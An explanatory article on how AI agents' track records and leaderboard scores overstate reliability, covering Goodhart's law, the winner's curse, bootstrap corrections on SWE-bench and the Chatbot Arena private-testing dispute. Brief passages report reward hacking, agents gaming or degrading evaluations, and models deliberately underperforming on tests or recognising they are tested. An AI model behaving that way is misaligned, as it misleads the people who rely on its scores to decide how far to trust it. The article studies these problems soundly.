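# Goodhart effects when AI agents are selected or trained on their track records

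## What is an agent's track record, and how can relying on it change it?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and surrounding software to carry out multi-step tasks on its own, such as fixing a bug in a program or compiling a market report from a dozen files. Its track record is the stored results of its past tasks, from tests or real use, which people usually summarize in a score such as a success rate. They want to know the agent's true reliability, the share of future tasks of the kind they care about that it would do properly. Nobody can observe that directly, so the score serves as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. Social scientists have known for about fifty years that a proxy tends to get worse once people use it to make choices or try to raise it. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and it affects agents' track records in several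 ways.

### Why people use records instead of checking

The alternative to trusting an agent's track record is to check each piece of its work, which takes a lot of effort. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an essay on doing research with AI agents, argues that a careful checker has to work out what the computation should have been, compare each step of the agent's work against that, and decide whether each deviation is a harmless variant or a real mistake. People who write the code themselves gain this understanding as they go. The checker therefore does nearly as much mental work as if there had been no agent, and the problem gets worse as tasks become more complex.

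Evaluation can look less demanding than that. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, uses tasks that take an expert seven hours on average, while an expert grader needed a little over an hour to compare finished pieces of work. But the graders only had to rank the pieces, and two experts agreed just 71% of the time. A dependable verdict on an agent takes much more work than one opinion on a single task. The published win rates rest on nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons per model.

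In software, where agents do a lot of their work, people have already stopped checking everything. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted reviews on 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) that agents had submitted to popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, about 16% had a review from a human, and the rest were reviewed only by other agents. Maintainers sometimes read a change without leaving a comment, so these figures somewhat overstate how much goes unchecked.

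*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that firms also have an economic reason to deploy unchecked work, because the cost of automating a task is falling faster than the cost of having a human check it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how thoroughly to check the result. In the model, small changes in the worker's or the AI's ability can make the worker switch abruptly from checked to unchecked delegation. Real workers see the AI's score rather than its ability, so a score that is a few points too high could be enough to make them stop checking.

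Some tasks are easy to check because a program can run tests on code or verify a formal proof. Open-ended research is harder to check. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, such work needs either expensive oversight or an agent one already trusts. The paper describes reputation as a proxy for an agent's "latent reliability and alignment", and notes that higher trust lets the person delegating spend less on monitoring. In effect, an agent's past results on tasks that could be checked stand in for checks on its new work.

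### What a record contains

In the simplest scheme that Tomašev and colleagues consider, each finished task adds an entry recording whether the agent succeeded, how much time and computing it used, whether it met its deadline and constraints, and how the person who commissioned the work rated the result. A single success rate leaves out most of this. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposal for a marketplace of agents, gives an invented example. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, which automated tests confirmed. A newcomer has completed 50 debugging tasks at 88%, but also 30 security audits at 85%, which human experts checked. For security work, the scheme ranks the newcomer higher because its record includes security tasks and the checks on them were stronger.

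Even a complete and accurate log would be only a proxy for the quality of an agent's work. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) starts from the premise that the quality of any non-trivial piece of work has more dimensions than an evaluation can cover. For example, automated tests can establish that a program returns the right answers on certain inputs, but not whether the next engineer will be able to understand it, and the log doesn't record that either.

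Suppose a company is choosing a coding agent from 20 candidates, each with a log of 200 past tasks that automated tests marked as successes or failures. An agent with 168 successes has a recorded score of 84%. The company plans to give the winner thousands of tasks without looking closely at most of the results. It could pay for an audit, a thorough and expensive check of a sample of finished work, but for now it has only the logs. Chance alone makes these scores imprecise. An agent whose true reliability is 80% will score between about 74% and 86% on 200 independent tasks 95% of the time.

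### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart was writing about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by targeting monetary aggregates, which measure the total amount of money in an economy. In Goodhart's own account, reposted on a central-banking blog as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), each country tended to pick the aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 explained part of the breakdown, but it seemed worst for the aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets.

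Goodhart told a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed" on it for control purposes, and he called this "Goodhart's Law". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers in 1976 and identifies "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the paper that first referred to the law. Goodhart later called the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

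Two things probably happened in that episode. Some of the stability that made an aggregate attractive must have been luck, which would not have lasted even if nobody had reacted to the target. People also did react. Goodhart stresses this second part and connects it to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a change of policy changes the behaviour of the people under it. Goodhart adds that the authorities themselves may adjust their conduct so that they can claim to have met the target. The company with 20 logs faces both problems, since it too is about to pick whatever has looked best so far.

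Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, had a similar idea at about the same time. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) suggests that Campbell arguably had it first. Campbell argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it was meant to monitor. One of his cases was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where contractors paid to raise pupils' test scores turned out to be teaching the answers to particular test items. The scores became less informative, and the teaching also got worse, which is a kind of damage that Goodhart's sentence doesn't mention.

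Wang and Huang use the names Goodhart and Campbell for a distinction of their own. An agent in the Goodhart regime games the evaluation system but leaves it intact, while an agent in the Campbell regime actively degrades the system. They conjecture that agents move from the first regime to the second above some threshold of capability, but offer only a partial formal analysis.

The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from neither. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in 1997 in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper about audit in British universities, and credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had published something close to it a year before. Taken literally, it is too strong. A success rate can lose part of its connection with reliability and still be a much better way to choose an agent than picking at random. The practical question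 is how much of the connection survives, which depends on what is weakening it.

### Four ways the link can weaken

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. For agents' records, "weakening" is a safer word than "collapse" because the loss is often partial. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, each possible state has a value *G* on the true goal and a value *M* on the metric. A decision-maker who cannot see *G* accepts only states where *M* is at least some cut-off *c*. For the company, the states are the 20 agents, *G* is true reliability, *M* is the recorded score, and *c* is the score needed to win the contract. Their paper distinguishes four mechanisms that produce Goodhart effects.

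In the **regressional** form, the metric equals the goal plus noise (*M* = *G* + error). Selecting for a high *M* therefore selects for both a high *G* and a large error in the agent's favor. If the best log shows 90%, that agent is probably both good and lucky, so the company should expect less than 90% from it. Statisticians call this overstatement in the top score the winner's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact metric. It occurs even when errors average out to zero across all 20 agents, because the top agent's error is still positive on average.

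In **extremal** Goodhart effects, a very high score can come from conditions unlike those in which people learned to trust the score. Sometimes a simple rule fits the ordinary range and fails outside it. At other times the relationship changes at a level *a*, so that *G* = *M* + *x* below it and *G* = *M* + *y* above it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Suppose 4% of the company's logged tasks have faulty tests, which reject correct work. Up to about 96%, a higher score means a better agent. Beyond that, an agent can gain only by matching the faults in the tests, so the candidate with 99% may be a worse choice than the one with 95%.

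**Causal Goodhart** occurs when the decision-maker's own action breaks the link between the score and what it is meant to measure. Suppose the company finds that vague instructions caused many of the failures in its logs, so its engineers start naming the file and function to change in every logged task. All the scores go up, but they no longer depend on finding the right file, which was part of what made some agents more reliable than others. The winner will still need that skill, because everyday requests are as vague as before. In a similar case from Manheim and Garrabrant, a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills, and the results of two tests become less closely related. This can happen even if neither the teacher nor the company misunderstands anything.

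**Adversarial Goodhart** happens when other people with their own goals can see the metric and exploit it. A vendor who knows that the company ranks agents by tests passed can put its effort into whatever raises that number, useful or not. Manheim and Garrabrant separate this from the cobra effect, where the decision-maker creates the problem by offering a reward, which in their notation adds the metric to the other party's existing goal. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. If the company paid vendors for each completed task, for example, vendors would soon divide the work into many very small tasks.

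These mechanisms often occur together, and all of them can affect a single log, but they need different remedies. For example, logging more tasks would reduce how much luck contributes to the company's top score, but it would not correct for faulty tests or for a vendor who has studied the tests.

### Who does the optimising

So far the company has only chosen among finished agents. It optimises by deciding which agent gets the work, and the agents themselves don't change. This selection is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects. Agents routinely use the same process internally on a smaller scale. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues had a model produce four versions of each piece of work and a second model pick the best. This is sensible, but the judge will tend to rate the winning version too highly, for the same reason that the best of 20 scores tends to be too high.

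Developers use records differently. They look at the scores, change the agent and run it again. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that many of GPT-5's failures were formatting errors, so they wrote a prompt telling the model to convert its files to images and inspect them. The model then did this in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Stray black squares, which had spoiled over half of its PDFs, disappeared, and its win rate against human experts rose by five percentage points. This looks like real improvement, and the instructions were not specific to any task. But a developer who makes a hundred such changes and keeps each one that raises the score will keep some that help only on the tasks tested.

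The standard protection is to score agents on held-out tasks, which developers keep out of training so that the scores measure performance on new work. This works as long as developers don't use the held-out scores to guide the next round of changes. That is hard to guarantee with leaderboards, which publicly rank agents by their scores on a common set of tasks. Buyers choose from the top of the list, and developers adjust their agents to get there.

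The third use is to train on the scores directly. In reinforcement learning, a model makes a very large number of attempts at tasks, and a program or another model gives each attempt a numerical reward. The training procedure then alters the model to make whatever earned a high reward more likely. If the reward is for passing tests, training strengthens every habit that makes tests pass, including habits that do so without getting the work done. Researchers call passing tests in this way reward hacking. The training procedure does the optimising, so nobody has to choose the best agent or read the results.

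A track record can go wrong in these ways without anyone deceiving anyone, though deception would make it worse. The buyer wants the best agent, the developer is fixing faults, and a training procedure has no intentions. The agent doesn't need to want to look good either. Wang and Huang explicitly call their model of gaming an "as if" model. It assumes only that an agent behaves as if it gave extra weight to what the evaluation measures, and one can estimate that weight by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation. Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they cite experiments in which leading models deliberately underperformed on tests or recognised that they were being tested.

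The three uses differ in how much pressure they put on the score. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of a Goodhart effect depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. A company choosing one agent from 20 candidates can apply only limited pressure. A developer with a year of nightly test runs can apply much more, and reinforcement learning can apply more still. An agent may have been through both before the company sees its log, and the company's own choice then adds to the pressure.

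## How much does the top score overstate an agent's reliability?

Suppose each of the 20 agents on the company's list would do 90% of future tasks properly. Their scores will still differ by chance, because each log covers only 200 tasks. For an agent with true reliability *p* and *N* independent tasks, the standard error of the score (its typical distance from *p* by chance) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). Here that is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2.1 percentage points. If the company picked an agent at random, its score would be right on average, but the company picks the agent with the highest score, which tends to be too high.

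When errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of 20 averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The best log should therefore show a success rate of about 90 + 1.87 × 2.1, or 94%. An exact calculation with whole numbers of successes gives 93.8%. The selected agent's recorded failure rate is about 6%, but its true rate is 10%, so a company that plans for 60 failures in the next thousand tasks will get about 100.

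The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever overestimated the prize the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a paper on bias and noise in decisions, cites figures from an earlier review. In classroom auctions of a jar worth \$8.00, the average winning bid was \$10.01. Groups of three or four bidders earned part of the profit that theory predicted, but groups of six or seven lost money.

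Adding candidates also increases how much the company's top score overstates reliability, but slowly. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the expected maximum of *n* normal errors as about (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴ standard errors. Going from 20 candidates to 100 raises this figure only from 1.87 to 2.50. Adding tasks helps more than removing candidates, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. The table shows the expected overstatement, in percentage points, when every candidate is 90% reliable. It uses the normal approximation, which is slightly too high for the shorter logs.

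| Candidates | 200 tasks each | 800 tasks each | 3,200 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

### The optimizer's curse

Every score in this example is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the company looked at that agent alone. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who chooses the option with the highest of several unbiased but noisy estimates should expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

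Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that the top score is, on average, at least as high as the true reliability of the agent that earned it. Call that agent the winner, and the agent with the highest true reliability the best agent. The winner scores at least as high as the best agent and is at most as reliable, so its score minus its reliability is at least as large as the same difference for the best agent. The best agent's difference is zero on average, so the winner's average overstatement can't be less than zero. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on the same result, it is zero only if the best agent is certain to get the top score.

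The overstatement is largest when the candidates are equally good. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) shows how it shrinks when three options differ in true value, and corrects an error that a reader found in the original simulation. With no gap between the options, the expected overstatement is 0.85 standard errors. With gaps of one standard error it is 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of two standard errors it is 0.21, and the choice is right 92% of the time. The original 2006 paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for gaps of one and two standard errors, so the overstatement shrinks much more slowly than that paper reported.

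The top score overstates reliability less when the candidates share the same luck. They often attempt the same tasks, and a batch with many easy ones raises every score without helping any particular agent to win. In *Decision System Engineering*, the expected overstatement is proportional to √(1 − λ), where λ is the correlation between the candidates' errors. If half of the error variance is common to all 20 agents, the company's expected overstatement falls from four points to 2.8. Differences in bias increase the overstatement. If the automated tests happen to be lenient towards one agent's coding style, the company will tend to select for that leniency as well as for luck.

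Error bars that don't account for selection can also mislead. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so a winner's score of 94% gives an interval from 90.7% to 97.3%, which misses the true 90%. With 20 equally reliable agents and 200 tasks, this interval misses the winner's true reliability about two times in three, rather than the intended one in 20. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) provides an interval that is valid for the winner, even when the candidates' errors depend on each other, and that adapts to the amount of selection bias.

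### Reading a score when agents differ

Real agents do differ, so part of a high score is deserved. Suppose that true reliabilities vary around 90% with a standard deviation of two points. Their variance is then 4, and luck on 200 tasks adds another 4.5. Let *r* be the share of the variance in scores that is real, here 4/8.5 or 0.47. If reliabilities and errors are both roughly normal, an agent's expected true reliability *G*, given its score *M*, is

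expected *G* = mean + *r* × (*M* − mean).

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it moves each score towards the mean. A score of 96% is six points above the mean, and 0.47 × 6 is 2.8, so the company should treat it as about 93%. The other 3.2 points, slightly more than half of the agent's apparent lead over the average, are luck.

The company doesn't need to correct further for having picked the top score, because shrinkage already gives each agent's expected reliability given the scores, all of which the company knows when it chooses. Smith and Winkler recommend essentially this remedy. On these assumptions, the top score among 20 logs will average 95.4%, and the true reliability of the agent behind it will average 92.6%. The score overstates the agent's reliability by almost three points, but the company still does 2.6 points better than if it had picked at random. If it could see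 true reliabilities, it would get an agent that is about 93.7% reliable.

In practice, the company has to estimate *r* from the same logs. It can take the variance of the 20 scores and subtract the 4.5 that chance alone would produce. This method is rough with so few agents. If the observed variance is one standard error too high or too low, the estimate of *r* could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6, and the corrected estimate for an agent that scored 96% could be anywhere from 91% to 94%. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* warns that people who are unsure how widely the true values are spread tend to assume too wide a spread, which leaves some of the overstatement in place. Hierarchical modelling estimates the common mean and spread along with the individual values. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman notes that Smith and Winkler used it, as did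 a paper he co-wrote that was published a year after theirs.

The top scorer is still the company's best pick after shrinkage, as long as every agent has attempted the same number of comparable tasks. All the scores then move towards the mean by the same proportion and stay in the same order.

When logs differ in length, the agent with the top score may be the wrong choice. Suppose one agent has succeeded on 48 of 50 tasks (96%) and another on 752 of 800 (94%). For the short log, *r* is only 0.18, so the company should expect about 91% from the first agent. For the long log, *r* is 0.78, so it should expect about 93% from the second. Even if the first agent had succeeded on all 50 tasks, the company should expect only about 92% from it.

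A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a more extreme example. Ten boxes are labeled with the number of coins inside. One label is accurate and reads 50. The other nine can be wrong by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest of them reads 60. Each of those nine boxes actually contains 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box holds.

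Fixed cut-offs have the same weakness. *Decision System Engineering* finds that a cut-off on raw scores admits too many candidates from the group with noisier scores, and that these are worse on average than the other candidates admitted. If the company shortlisted every agent above 95%, agents with 50-task logs would get through roughly ten times as often as agents with 800-task logs. The shortlisted agents with short logs would average about 91% true reliability, and those with long logs about 94%. Applying the cut-off to shrunken scores favours agents with long logs instead, so an excellent new agent may be left out because its log is short.

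### Luck at the top of real leaderboards

Public leaderboards often have dozens of entries with similar scores, so luck could easily decide who comes first. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck matters on 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?* ("SOTA" means "state of the art", the usual term for a record score.) Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from 12 code repositories, where an agent's score is the share of issues it resolves. The February 2026 version of the leaderboard, which they analysed, had 173 entries, two of which tied for first with 79.2%.

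Nobody knows the entries' true reliabilities, so Xu and colleagues reran the contest many times on random selections of the existing tasks. Their method, called an *m*-out-of-*N* bootstrap, works as follows:

1. Draw *m* tasks at random from the *N* in the benchmark, putting each task back after drawing it. Keep every entry's result on each task drawn. For 500 tasks, they set *m* to 268, which is 500 to the power 0.9, rounded down.
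2. Rank the entries by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take whichever entry came first, and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks. Do the same for every other position.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences for each position.
5. Multiply each average by √(*m*/*N*), here 0.73, because luck has less influence on 500 tasks than on 268. Subtract the result from the published score at that position.

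The method treats the full benchmark as the truth and each random draw of tasks as a benchmark. An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time, as many as the benchmark contains, but that works badly when entries are nearly tied. Two equally good entries will have slightly different published scores by chance, and a draw of 500 tasks preserves too much of that gap. Smaller draws are noisy enough to obscure it but still show large gaps. Xu and colleagues prove that the correction removes the main part of the bias when entries fall into tiers of exactly equal reliability, with clear gaps between tiers. The remaining bias shrinks faster than 1/√*N* as the benchmark grows. They call the exact tiers an idealization, since real agents are rarely identical.

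On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowers the two leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The 0.9 points are an average over first and second place, because the leaders are tied, and the figure for first place alone is 1.1. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for the top position ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it exceeds one point in seven of them. These six show the range:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score (%) | Corrected (%) | Entries in top tier |
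|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.30 | 43.43 | 4 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |

The two largest corrections are for benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Tau2 Telecom is also fairly small, but its leader is far enough ahead that luck had little to do with the result.

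The order of the entries is more doubtful than their scores. Xu and colleagues use the same random draws to count how often each entry lands at each rank, and they publish these counts with the corrected scores in a Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report, or RULER. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of draws, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. The middle 80% of each leader's ranks ran from first to sixth. Xu and colleagues group entries into a tier when their 80% ranges all share at least one rank, which puts 13 entries in the top tier, or 24 if they use 95% ranges. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) instead builds ranges of plausible ranks from pairwise tests between models, and finds that rankings also vary substantially across the subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

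During 2025 the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Seven of those gains were smaller than the 0.9 points by which the February 2026 leaders' scores were probably inflated. The seven gains could still be real, because the previous record-holder had probably been lucky too, and some of that luck cancels out when the two scores are compared. But a buyer who switched agents after each new record would often have been acting on a difference too small for 500 tasks to establish.

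### How far to trust the correction

Xu and colleagues checked their correction by splitting each benchmark's tasks into random halves 200 times. Each time, they ranked the entries on one half and scored them on the other. On SWE-bench Verified, the first-placed entry scored an average of 1.96 points lower on the second half, and the correction reduced this error to 0.18 points. Across all 14 benchmarks, it reduced the average error for first place from 2.38 points to 0.73.

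The top score on half a benchmark should overstate the winner's reliability by about √2 times as much as the top score on the whole benchmark. Dividing 1.96 by √2 gives an estimated overstatement of 1.4 points for the full SWE-bench Verified, so the published correction may be slightly too small. The results for other values of *m* also suggest this, since smaller draws give corrections of up to 1.9 points for first place, and Xu and colleagues call their default conservative.

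They also simulated 100 benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew every entry's true reliability. On average, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high before the correction and 0.21 points too high after it. A standard form of shrinkage removed only 22% of the bias, probably because they fitted it to all 173 entries, many of them far weaker than the leaders. With such a wide range of entries, most of the spread in scores reflects real differences in reliability, so *r* comes out close to 1 and the formula barely moves the top scores, even though the leaders are closely bunched. The company should therefore estimate *r* only from serious candidates for the job, leaving out old or weak agents that would widen the spread.

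Even the better method corrects only the average overstatement. In the simulation, it reduced the typical error (root mean square) in the winner's score from 1.97 points to 1.55. Most of the remaining error was ordinary sampling error, which no adjustment to a single log can remove.

The correction also treats tasks as independent draws from one population. That assumption is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified, because an agent that handles one codebase well may do well on all the issues from that codebase. When Xu and colleagues let tasks from the same repository vary together, the correction for first place hardly changed (1.16 points instead of 1.12), but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to four. On Tau2 Telecom, the same kind of change raised the correction from 0.18 points to 1.05, but this is weak evidence because there were only three groups of tasks. The method can also overcorrect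 when one entry is clearly ahead. In an artificial contest between two models ten points apart, the average correction was 0.18 points, although the true bias was less than 0.01.

Xu and colleagues' correction doesn't cover several other sources of error. They used one set of recorded results, so they didn't measure how much an agent's score would change if it attempted the same tasks again. Nor does the correction account for contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, which is a separate concern for SWE-bench Verified. Vendors may also try many versions privately and submit only the best, which adds candidates that nobody else can count.

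Keeping the tasks secret does not remove the winner's curse. If the company ran each of its 20 agents once on 200 new tasks it had shown to nobody, and all the agents were 90% reliable, the best would still score about 94%. Secrecy can prevent contamination and stop vendors from tuning their agents to the test, but the overstatement comes from ranking noisy scores, so Xu and colleagues expect it on private benchmarks too.

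Adding tasks to the test reduces the overstatement, but it takes a lot of them. Xu and colleagues estimate that a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to bring the expected overstatement down to half a point, and about 10,000 for a quarter of a point. Testing the winner again on new tasks usually takes less work, because good luck in the first round has no effect on the second.

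## Which failures never reach the record?

To correct a top score for luck, a buyer has to know how many candidates competed for it. The company with 20 logs would count 20, but if each vendor had privately run ten versions of its agent on 200 tasks and sent in only the best log, the real number would be 200. If all 200 candidates are 90% reliable, the top score will be more than five points too high, instead of about four with 20 candidates. The 20 logs are accurate, but the company never sees the other 180. Buyers similarly miss a supplier's earlier failures when it restarts under a new name.

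The record lacks failures that nobody noticed, as well as results that vendors knowingly withhold. Publication rules can't add the unnoticed failures to the record.

### The Chatbot Arena dispute

The best-documented case of withheld results comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public leaderboard for chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, each chatbot has a strength *θ*, and chatbot *i* beats chatbot *j* with probability *θᵢ*/(*θᵢ* + *θⱼ*). The rating is 1000 + 400 × log₁₀ *θ*, so a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of the time.

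In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team began investigating because the site seemed to show Cohere's model less often than its rivals, and they learned that some providers were testing several unreleased versions at once under code names. From January to March 2025, they ran a script that asked the anonymous models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard, 27 private models identified themselves as Meta's and ten as Google's. A separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. Meta released its Llama 4 models shortly afterwards. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misreport their origin, and 14 private models never stated theirs.

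Under an earlier version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site ended such a test by giving the provider the rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes, then removing the model. The provider could release whichever version had done best and say nothing about the rest. Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's 27 versions, so they could not measure how much Meta gained.

In April 2025, Arena said that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted by the software blogger Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version that Meta had released for download. Until then, anyone who chose the downloadable version for its rating was relying on a different model's record.

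Singh and colleagues also tried private testing. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. Those scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

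In a point-by-point reply, Arena objected that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the scores are no evidence of a difference. That is right, but it doesn't really answer the complaint, because the copies are the same model. The whole 17-point gap must therefore be luck, and a provider who may publish only the higher score benefits from that luck. The intervals extend about 21 points either side, which implies a standard error of about 11 points for each copy, so two identical models will differ by 12 points on average. The 38-point gap between the larger models is about 2.2 times its standard error, so those two versions probably did differ in how much voters liked them.

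### How much of the gain was luck?

Singh and colleagues also simulated a provider whose versions had an average rating of 1200. In the published text, testing 20 versions raises the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, responds to an earlier plot that showed a gain of about 100. It argues that the size of the gain depends entirely on how widely the simulated versions vary, which Singh and colleagues chose. It also argues that the simulation combines the luck in a version's score with the benefit of finding a version that really is better, and Arena considers finding better versions part of a benchmark's job.

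Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real votes and giving every version the same true rating, so any gain had to come from luck. Among 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, the best score was about 11 points too high.

The expected-maximum formula used earlier for the company's 20 agents gives a quick check. For evenly matched models, the standard error of an Arena rating is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000. The largest of 50 normal errors averages 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues get 17.7 for the same case because they use √(2 ln *N*) for the expected maximum. That expression is accurate only for very large *N*, and for 50 it gives 2.80 instead of 2.25.

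In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated the effect separately by resampling 4,676 Arena contests. With a median of 163 votes per model, the best of 27 versions gained 45 points. Messing projects a gain of 10 points at 3,464 votes, the median for a model at launch.

| Estimate | Versions | Votes for each | Points gained by luck | Expected-maximum check |
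|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 50 | 3,000 | 11 | 14 |
| Singh and colleagues | 50 | 3,000 | 18 | 14 |
| Messing | 27 | 3,464 | 10 | 12 |
| Messing | 27 | 163 | 45 | 54 |

All four estimates are within about 25% of the check, so Arena's figure has the right order of magnitude, and luck alone could not plausibly add 100 points at these vote counts, although 11 points is still enough to overtake a close rival.

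Arena is also right that the effect of this luck shrinks as votes accumulate. If the winning version collects another 3,000 votes after release, and Arena pools them with the first 3,000, the expected overstatement halves. Most agent benchmarks don't have this advantage, because the overstatement in a score on a fixed set of tasks doesn't shrink after the vendor submits it.

Private testing can bring a much larger gain when the versions really differ. In an example in their appendix, where true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, Singh and colleagues put the gain from testing 50 versions at about 56 points. The more exact multiplier gives 47, of which the shrinkage formula attributes about 43 to a real difference in rating and four to luck. The published rating would therefore be nearly accurate for the version the provider releases, as Arena argues. But a provider who enters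 only one version forgoes those 43 points, so the leaderboard may rank it below a rival whose typical model is worse. The chosen version is also better specifically at winning Arena votes, which may or may not make it more useful for anything else.

### Who received the data

Each private test also sends the provider real prompts from Arena's users. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% when it tested one version to 19.4% when it tested three. Singh and colleagues estimate that over the whole period OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. In their sample, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to about 34% of a day's contests, around ten times the highest share for the non-profit Allen AI.

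Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% of its contests, and that the study had left out models such as Llama. The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as "open". Singh and colleagues count models with downloadable weights but restrictive licences separately, at 29.7%, and adding these to the fully open-source models gives 38.6%. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that large labs tend to have several of them. This may explain the imbalance, but large labs still benefit from it.

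To measure how useful the Arena data were, Singh and colleagues gave three copies of one of Cohere's smaller models the same amount of training but varied the share of the data that came from Arena. They tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging each ArenaHard answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
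|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the exam score didn't improve. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the change in win rate corresponds to a gain of about 200 points against that opponent, far more than luck could produce. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a static test scored by a model, with no human votes, so the result doesn't establish a gain on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that figure is for models in general, and the correlation could be weaker for models trained on Arena data, because the training may have improved the judge's ratings more than the voters'. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data help on Arena-style prompts, but it only weakly supports any estimate of the gain in rating points.

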